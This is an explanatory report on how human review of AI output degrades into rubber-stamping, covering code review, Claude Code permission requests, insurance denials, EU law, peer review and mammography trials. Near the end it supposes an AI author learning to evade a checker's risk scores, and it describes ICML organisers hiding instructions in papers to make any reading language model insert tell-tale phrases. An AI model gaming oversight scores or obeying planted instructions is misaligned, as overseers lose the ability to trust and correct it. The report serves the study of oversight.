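| Supporting information | Accuracy | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
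|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Language model's explanation | 80.8% | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw explanations were significantly worse at catching wrong answers, though as confident as everyone else. By the same calculation, they rejected only 2 percent of correct answers, compared with 9 percent in the full-article group and 16 percent in the passages group. Sensitivity (d′) was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, so the explanations seem to have made people more lenient without making them much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

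An organisation could easily miss this. If only 5 percent of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved in the same way, the explanation group would have been the most accurate while still missing most of the errors. It would have scored 95 percent, compared with 90 percent for the article group and 84 percent for the passage group.

The comparison put the language model at a disadvantage, however. The researchers asked it to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that it would check whether the answer was correct. It sometimes produced objections anyway. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an assistant mostly supports the author's mistakes, as it might if their errors were highly correlated. An assistant instructed to look for faults could do better.

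Passages worked well for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate, but their lead over the passage group was not statistically significant.

### AI critics

An AI critic does look for faults, and it lists problems instead of giving a verdict. OpenAI trained an early one, CriticGPT, from its GPT-4 model in 2024. To test it, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written code. CriticGPT found more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each review.

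Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, but their reviews were no more thorough than its own. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms. They would probably not have caught a fault that CriticGPT missed.

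The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed 24 percent of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without a critique, second raters lowered the rating that much only 6 percent of the time. Some of this difference must come from real faults, but people may also have accepted wrong criticisms.

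CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code. Its successor at OpenAI can read a whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let it miss some faults to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. This is sensible, but it makes a clean review weaker evidence that the code is sound, and the researchers warn against treating one as a guarantee. In a test on known faults, the reviewer also found a smaller share in AI-written code than in human-written code.

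In the November 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues, three of Anthropic's Claude models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All the changes had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by the stricter standard. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 67 percent of the wrong changes at its lowest effort setting and 45 percent at a high one. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at either setting. A high-effort review cost about 12 cents.

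These cases were unusually hard because ordinary tests had already removed the obvious failures. Some of the accepted changes may also have been correct, because there are doubts about the stricter tests. By the researchers' figures, if 16.7 percent of incoming changes are wrong, a high-effort review raises the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83.3 to 91.2 percent. That is good value for 12 cents, but about one in eleven accepted changes would still be wrong.

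*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that programmers adopted 16.6 percent of AI agents' suggestions and 56.5 percent of human reviewers'. Adoption is a poor measure of whether a suggestion was right, since people may ignore good advice from a tool they distrust, but someone still has to read the suggestions that nobody adopts.

AI help can add to a reviewer's work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which an AI system wrote code to address reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see this code, because they felt responsible for checking it too. Meta then showed it in full only to the programmer who had to make the change, and review times returned to normal.

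## When does human review become rubber-stamping?

Reviewers with more work than time can keep up by approving items they have barely looked at, and outsiders can't easily tell when they start doing so. Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its requests to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that they are rubber-stamping, because most of the commands are probably safe. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent.

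The approval rate can't show whether anything in an item could have changed the reviewer's decision. Time per case is more useful, because a reviewer who approves a document faster than anyone could read it did not read it. A long time proves little, since a document can stay open while the reviewer does something else. Records of what the reviewer opened have a similar limit. They can show that a reviewer never opened the source, and so can't have checked a summary against it, but they can't show that a reviewer who opened the source read it.

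Reversals, decisions that are later overturned, come closer to measuring mistakes, but they include only the mistakes that someone notices and corrects. Seeded errors are the best test, provided that they resemble real faults and the organisation also checks reviewers' decisions on sound work.

### How missed faults grow with the workload

A simple model shows how quickly a heavier workload can turn a careful reviewer into a poor one. Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes a day and divides them equally among the items, and that 10 percent of the items contain a fault. The chance of catching a fault in t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/10), so the reviewer catches 63 percent of faults in 10 minutes and 86 percent in 20. With N items a day, the expected number of missed faults is

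0.1 × N × exp(−480 / (10N)).

If AI help doubles the speed of detection, the 10 inside the exponential becomes 5.

| Items a day | Minutes per item | Faulty items | Share of faults missed | Faults missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 2 | 9% | 0.18 |
| 80 | 6 | 8 | 55% | 4.4 |
| 80, with AI help | 6 | 8 | 30% | 2.4 |

A reviewer given four times as many items misses 24 times as many faults, because there are more faults to find and less time to check each item. Doubling the speed of detection prevents less than half of the additional misses. Even if AI help made detection four times as fast, the reviewer would miss 0.73 faults a day, since each item would get the same scrutiny as before but four times as many would be faulty. Detection would have to be about six times as fast to bring misses back to the original 0.18 a day.

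The approval rate shows hardly any of this. If the reviewer never rejects sound work, the rate rises only from 91 percent at the lighter workload to 95 percent at the heavier one.

Unlike in the model, real reviewers can spend longer on items that look risky, which would reduce the number of missed faults. But they need a few minutes to understand an item before they can find anything wrong with it, so six minutes of review may catch fewer faults than the formula implies. A reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge would miss some faults however long they looked. The model also ignores fatigue, wrongly rejected items and the time needed to write up a rejection.

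Its most optimistic assumption is that AI help speeds up the detection of every fault equally. Suppose instead that the AI doubles the speed of detection for half of the faults, and that the reviewer misses all the others because they trust the AI when it flags nothing. At 80 items a day, 5.2 faults would then get through, more than without AI help.

### When the reviewer overrates the author

In the example, the workload fixes the time per item. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same detection formula, which comes from search theory, but lets the reviewer decide how long to check. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, R the minutes needed to fix one, and c the minutes that a missed error costs later. A reviewer who wants to keep the total as low as possible should check only if the author's error rate is above

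q† = κ / (c − R),

and should then spend κ × ln(q / q†) minutes, where q is the error rate. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10 and missing it costs 600, checking pays off once more than about 0.85 percent of drafts are wrong.

A better AI author does not necessarily lead to fewer missed errors. Above the cutoff, a reviewer who knows the true error rate responds to a better author by checking less, so the work gets faster but the same share of faulty drafts gets through. This result depends on the exact detection formula and holds only roughly under other assumptions.

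Overrating the author also looks like efficiency. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra missed errors turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes (provided the true rate is above about 8.5 percent). A reviewer who underrates the author by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes, so a reviewer who is unsure should lean towards distrust.

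Lijo tested the idea with a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer instead of a person. The model checked short AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from company accounts, and could look up one line of the accounts at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of the briefs were wrong.

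In one test, 30 percent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the AI model reviewing them had the correct error rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3 percent, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with an error. Its judgment of the evidence it saw was no worse, since it corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. A warning to treat the 3 percent rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

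The reviewer reasoned correctly from faulty information, since skipping the check was the right choice for an author that errs 3 percent of the time. People don't usually have the costs written out for them, and they may respond less sharply than the model did. In a related test, the model checked either everything or nothing in nearly all of its reviews, which is probably less common among people.

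The closest human evidence in Lijo's paper is an experiment on management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI took 38 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. Either overtrust or the low stakes of an experiment would explain this result.

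The model also implies that an organisation can be right to stop checking if it has first audited drafts to measure the error rate. Reviewers who drift into approving everything usually haven't done this. By a standard statistical rule, an organisation can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the cutoff q† after about 3/q† audited drafts in a row without an error, which is 67 drafts for a cutoff of 4.5 percent and about 350 for 0.85 percent.

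### Code review after output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 44 changes a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90 percent of changes as written by AI.

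The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

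Despite these percentages, reviewers don't seem to have stopped trying. The volume of changes tripled, and people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for detailed reviews, and most of the extra work went through without one. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

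Approving a change without comment isn't necessarily rubber-stamping. The reviewer may have read the change and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have made the obvious comments. People also didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first review.

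Each developer made more reversals, but reversals grew more slowly than changes, so they did not increase as a share of all changes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. A programmer reverses a change only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is better than patching it. The figures therefore don't count security holes that nobody has found, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The company may also have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes, which would make AI-written code look better than it is.

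Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while new features per developer grew 2.1-fold. This could mean that reviewers were missing faults, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Planting known faults among the changes would have tested the reviews much better than either measure.

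The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may be responsible for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. Developers with little responsibility for the code got AI-assisted changes approved faster than core members did, although we would expect their work to need more checking.

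AI tools don't seem to have solved the problem of review volume. Nearly all the developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had experience with AI review, and 79 percent used AI to understand changes or guide their reviews. Those who used it for review did not report fewer difficulties with volume. The tools may still help, since the developers with the most work to review may be the most likely to adopt them.

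### Permission requests from coding agents

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, so they are clearly willing to disagree with it, but they reject only 3 percent of its requests to run a command. Some of this difference would exist even if users read everything, because a plan involves choices about what to build, which users may dispute, while a command is usually a routine step in work they have already requested.

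Anthropic used a seeded error to test whether people were reading permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one of the permission requests on the screen with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6 percent of the time. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent once a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

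This is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97 percent approval rate. It may still overstate the problem in real work, because the testers were in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. The decline during sessions is consistent with habituation, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking through fastest from the start.

Anthropic ran the study in support of a change it made in August 2026, when an automatic check replaced most permission requests by default for many Claude Code users. The check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. The study doesn't give a comparable rate of wrongly blocked safe commands, so it's unclear how much of the check's advantage comes from being stricter.

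The published counts also show that adding a tired human reviewer to a fairly good automatic check would have made almost no difference here. The automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers rejected only 6 of those, or about 5 percent. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have caught 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the automatic check alone. Those 116 commands may have been harder to recognise, though, and a person who saw only a few requests a day might pay more attention to each.

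By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had already written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97 percent figure therefore covers only the requests that people saw. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Insurance claims reviewed in seconds

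Most errors in reviewing code and permission requests are false acceptances. In health insurance, a reviewer can instead be approving a refusal. Cigna, a large US insurer, uses a process called PxDx to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis code. If the two don't match under the company's coverage policy, the claim goes to a staff doctor, who can sign off on the denial.

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that Cigna doctors signed denials without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, citing ProPublica's figures, reports that Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022 and that its doctors spent an average of 1.2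 seconds on each. That would be about 100 hours in total.

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients. The company argues that PxDx speeds up payment for covered treatments, and that doctors reviewed the treatment, the diagnosis code and the relevant policy before approving a denial. It also says the policies are based on published medical evidence.

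The patients also allege that one Cigna doctor rejected 60,000 claims in a month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). This figure doesn't depend on the disputed average. If it is true, a doctor who spent 160 hours that month on nothing else would have had less than 10 seconds per claim. That is too short to read a patient's file but could be long enough to confirm that a code is missing from a list. Whether the reviews were rubber stamps therefore depends on what the doctors were supposed to decide. The patients say each claim required an individual medical judgement, and Cigna says its coverage policies had already settled the question.

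Reversals are no easier to interpret here than in code review. Axios reports that Cigna overturned about 80 percent of the denials that patients appealed. That doesn't mean 80 percent of all denials were wrong, because patients probably appeal when they have a strong case, and an appeal can include medical information that the first reviewer never had. Cigna also can't assume that the denials nobody appealed were right, since some patients will have paid the bill or given up.

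No court has yet ruled on whether the reviews were adequate. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let two others proceed, one for breach of the insurer's duty to act in members' interests and one under California's unfair competition law. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August 2026, both sides proposed that the patients apply in October 2026 to sue on behalf of a larger group and that written arguments continue until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

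Time records can also cause rubber-stamping if managers use them to demand speed. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases. Debby Day, who worked there for nearly 15 years, told them that in 2020 her managers warned her to work faster or risk losing her job. She had been finding mistakes in the files that nurses prepared. In one request for a newborn's epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient, and Day said the request would certainly have been denied if she had not corrected this. This is one former employee's account, but it shows how time targets can penalise reviewers for doing the checks that make review useful.

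### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

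These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Ordinary code review is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

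The Act sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, since flawed advice misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial despite their AI training. An employer could warn reviewers about the bias but still give them six minutes for a 24-minute task. Regulators might reasonably call such oversight ineffective, but they would have to decide what evidence to ask for. The technical standards still in preparation could fill this gap, for example by requiring tests with known errors.

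Rubber-stamping already matters legally under the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Data protection authorities have said that a company can't avoid the restriction by having a person routinely apply the machine's result without any influence over it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

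### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. He compared what 41 policies on government use of algorithms expect of people with research on how people behave. He concluded that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell one from the other.

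In his view, the harm comes from the reassurance that human review provides. A government agency may justify using an algorithm that would be unacceptable on its own by saying that an official makes the final decision. If the official can't reliably catch the algorithm's mistakes, the public is exposed to its risks without the protection that justified its use. Blame also shifts from the people who chose and built the system to the official who signed the decision.

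The experiments and the Claude Code study support the first part of his argument, but human review is not always that weak. In the Google DeepMind study, people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low. The claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems is harder to test, because testing it requires knowing what agencies would have done without the rules.

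The Cigna lawsuit offers evidence both for and against requiring human review. According to the patients, California law already required doctors to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, yet they got only a formal signature. But the requirement gives them grounds to sue. Without it, a refusal by software alone might have been harder to challenge.

Green proposes two requirements for agencies instead of simply removing the human reviewer. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a say on whether to adopt the algorithm. Anthropic's study with seeded commands is close to the kind of evidence he has in mind, but the company tested its own product and needed no one else's approval to act on the result.

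## Which review designs keep human judgement independent?

An agency following Green's proposal would need to know which forms of oversight the evidence supports. Human review adds most when the reviewer catches faults that the AI misses, which is less likely if the reviewer starts from the AI's answer or has no time to look further. Several designs are meant to protect the reviewer's own judgement, but researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

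### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In the simplest design, the reviewer reads the case and records a decision before the software shows the AI's answer. The reviewer can still change the decision, but the original stays on file, so the organisation can count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

The idea comes from research on forced reflection, which makes people think about a case before they can take an AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that these designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a later study by Li and colleagues, in which guided reflection combined with explanations reduced over-reliance and made people better at predicting diabetes.

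A suggested number also influences people less when it arrives late, even if they have written nothing down. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), about 290 people made an estimate after seeing a suggested number either before or after the background information. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the suggestion by the distance between the truth and the suggestion, so a lower score means the estimate was closer to the suggestion. The score averaged 0.51 when the suggestion came first and 0.68 when it came later. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because the published effect (0.52 standard deviations) is smaller than the one the averages imply (about 0.8).

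People can still abandon a judgement after recording it. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment moved, on average, about halfway from their unaided estimates to the AI's number. However, they had given those estimates two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them.

Recording reviewers' confidence may also help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers from 27 people who had disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 percent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. However, the researchers did this analysis after the fact on a small group, and a confident reviewer who is wrong will also resist good advice.

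*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test with professionals. In the trial, 70 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with help from a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 answered first using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of it with their own.

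The doctors who answered first scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's analysis and 82 percent afterwards. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. The 3-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. But the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points (95 percent interval 1 to 16).

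This counts against deciding first, but only when the advice is good. The AI scored 87 percent on its own, so most doctors gained by moving towards it. Deciding first is meant to protect people from wrong advice, and average scores with a strong adviser are a poor test of that protection. Among the doctors who answered first, scores on the key decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Nobody can make the same count for the AI-first group, because there is no record of what those doctors would have decided alone.

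Doctors took 688 seconds per case when they answered first, compared with 631 when the AI answered first. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds, or about 15 percent, when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

The trial also showed that the AI can copy the person's answer. Doctors who answered first gave their diagnoses to the same system that was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3 percent of the time when the AI had. A reviewer could easily mistake this copying for confirmation. To avoid it, the organisation should have the AI produce its answer without access to the reviewer's.

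### Deciding first takes time

Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment suggests that deciding first can backfire if the reviewer is in a hurry. Participants had to decide whether a town should accept a settlement from a company that had polluted its water. Their essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the source documents and assessments of the sources' trustworthiness, and lost points for invented material, writing errors and repetition.

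| When the language model was available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Giving participants the model only in the final third of the session is the closest to having them decide first, and it gave the worst results in 10-minute sessions. These participants had the model for just over three minutes, and 38 percent of them said they couldn't use it effectively. In 30-minute sessions, participants with late access did as well as people working alone. The reversal between short and long sessions is statistically clear, although none of the differences between the 30-minute groups is significant on its own.

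With enough time, late access also made the essays less one-sided. Participants who had the model for the last 10 of 30 minutes made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but the gap between their arguments for and against the settlement was about one argument smaller. Eight of the 48 had written only arguments against the settlement before the model became available, then added about two in favour. A reviewer who has already formed a view could similarly use an AI to find the case against it.

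Reviewing is different from writing an essay, but an organisation that makes reviewers decide before seeing the AI's answer should probably give them more time. Otherwise they may enter any answer just to reveal it. Asking for a written reason makes this harder. The organisation could also check whether initial decisions on cases with known faults are better than guesses.

### A ban on AI that many reviewers ignored

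Another way to protect judgement is to restrict what reviewers may ask an AI to do. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested this in 2026, when 17,886 people reviewed 24,661 papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies, both meant to leave judgement to the reviewer. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their writing, but not to assess the paper, suggest criticisms or draft the review.

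Authors could insist on the ban but didn't for 16,877 papers in the main track. The researchers randomly chose 10 percent of these papers for review under the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy. They also randomly assigned reviewers who would accept either policy, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. This gave them 940 papers with at least one review from each group. The table shows the comparison between papers.

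| Outcome | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review, characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length is larger than chance would readily explain. The comparison within the 940 papers is cleaner, because papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers who worked under the ban. It also found no clear difference in scores, with a gap of 0.002 points and a 95 percent interval of about 0.07 either way.

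Area chairs, the senior researchers who manage the reviewers, rated reviews slightly higher for papers under the permissive policy. The gap was 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for length halved it. Within the 940 papers, there was no gap in these ratings.

However, many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban (165 of 732) said they had used a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent (155 of 425) reported at least one forbidden use. The most common forbidden uses were brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2 percent), drafting parts of the review (16.2 percent) and identifying the paper's strengths or weaknesses (14.8 percent).

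The true rates may be higher, because the organisers excluded reviewers they had already caught and some respondents may not have been candid. Software that detects AI-written text classified only 48 percent of reviews from the group randomly assigned to the AI ban as human-written, compared with 35 percent from the permissive group. Such software makes mistakes and can't distinguish reviewers who asked AI for a verdict from those who only asked it to improve their wording.

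Noncompliance makes the two groups more alike, so it shrinks any difference between them. The experiment measures the effect of assigning a policy, which is smaller than the effect of using a language model. If the policy affects scores only by changing what reviewers do with AI, then roughly

effect of a use = effect of the policy / difference in the share of reviewers who did it.

In the survey, 91.5 percent of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5 percent under the ban used a language model at all. Dividing the margin of error by this difference of 69 percentage points widens it from 0.07 to 0.10 points on the six-point scale, which is still small. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that language models, as reviewers mostly used them, didn't raise or lower scores on average.

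It is much weaker evidence about letting an AI do the judging. If 36.5 percent of reviewers under the permissive policy had AI help with judgement and nobody under the ban did, the margin is 0.19 points. If everyone who broke the ban also had such help, the groups differ by only 14 percentage points and the margin is half a point, which could decide a borderline paper. These figures are rough because the survey also covered reviewers who were not randomly assigned.

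The near-identical average scores also don't show that reviewers' judgement stayed independent. Language models could raise some scores and lower others, or lead several reviewers to make the same mistake, without changing the average. The main outcomes didn't include how often reviewers of the same paper agreed or whether they found its real faults.

The ban was hard to enforce, even with a severe penalty. The organisers hid instructions in the papers under the ban that told any language model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its output. This caught about 1.5 percent of the reviews written under the ban, and the organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the offending reviewers. But this method could only catch reviewers who gave the file to a model and left the phrases in the review.

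Reviewers who admitted questionable use of language models often blamed their workload, time pressure or uncertainty about the rules. One said they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". A ban is easy to announce but doesn't reduce the workload, and 76 percent of the reviewers who used a language model said it saved them time.

Some respondents suggested that the conference provide its own language model and log how reviewers use it. The conference could also lock the model until the reviewer has recorded a score. This would be easier to enforce than a rule about outside tools, though reviewers could still use them.

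An AI can also comment on the finished review instead of the paper. The reviewer has already judged the paper by then, so the AI has less chance to shape the first impression. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2025. Of the reviewers who received automated feedback, 27 percent revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.

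### A trial where AI cut the reading work

Breast screening in Sweden is the best example of AI reducing reviewers' work with no sign of lower quality. Normally, two radiologists examine every mammogram, and the second can see what the first decided. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system determined how many radiologists examined each mammogram.

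In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI could highlight suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without these marks. The table covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group, apart from 306 whose examinations the AI couldn't score.

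| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 72.3 |

The second radiologist therefore looked at about 7 percent of examinations, but those contained 85 percent of the cancers that screening found. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the full trial the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44 percent fewer than the control group's 109,692. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the rate of false alarms was about the same.

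*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many cancers doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years. This count matters because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be up to 18 percent higher with AI, which is just inside the 20 percent limit the researchers had set in advance.

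Screening caught 80.5 percent of these cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and 98.5 percent of healthy women got a clear result in both groups. Some of the improvement may be less valuable than it looks, because the AI group had 68 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the control group, and a few of those might never have caused harm. The safest conclusion is that nearly half the readings were unnecessary.

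In the trial, Lång and colleagues wanted the risk scores to influence the radiologists' judgement rather than leave it independent, so that the radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. This fits the earlier rule that a reviewer should need less evidence of a fault when faults are common. The design works only if the scores are accurate, because an image that shows cancer but has a low score gets a single reader, who expects to find nothing. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow once radiologists believe the AI is safe.

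Most people who review AI output lack the conditions that made this possible. The trial reduced readings by removing a second reader, and every woman still had at least one. Where only one person checks each item, removing nearly half the checks would leave nearly half the items unchecked. The trial also didn't shorten the time radiologists had for each reading, whereas an organisation that uses AI to double each reviewer's caseload leaves less time for each item.

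The 16 radiologists were also experienced. Twelve read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The developers had built the AI using more than 200,000 examinations. A cancer registry and two years of follow-up showed which cancers screening had missed, but few organisations ever learn whether the AI output they approve is correct.

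Finally, unlike tumours, AI outputs can change in response to risk scoring. If developers train an AI author partly on whether its work looks safe to a checking system, the riskiest outputs may stop receiving high scores. An organisation could guard against this by also sending a random sample of items scored as low-risk to two reviewers.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person judges the same item without seeing the first verdict, and a third person or a meeting settles disagreements. If each reviewer misses 20 percent of faults independently, together they miss 4 percent. Real reviewers do worse, because a fault that is hard for one person to find is usually hard for others too.

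In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), second readers saw the marks that another radiologist or an AI had made. Four radiologists each read mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. By the published counts, the first reading missed a cancer 52 times, and the second reader found it in 20 of those cases (38 percent). Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reading had correctly marked. Some of the missed cancers were probably hard to see, and no group read without seeing the earlier marks, so the experiment can't show how much those marks hindered the second readers.

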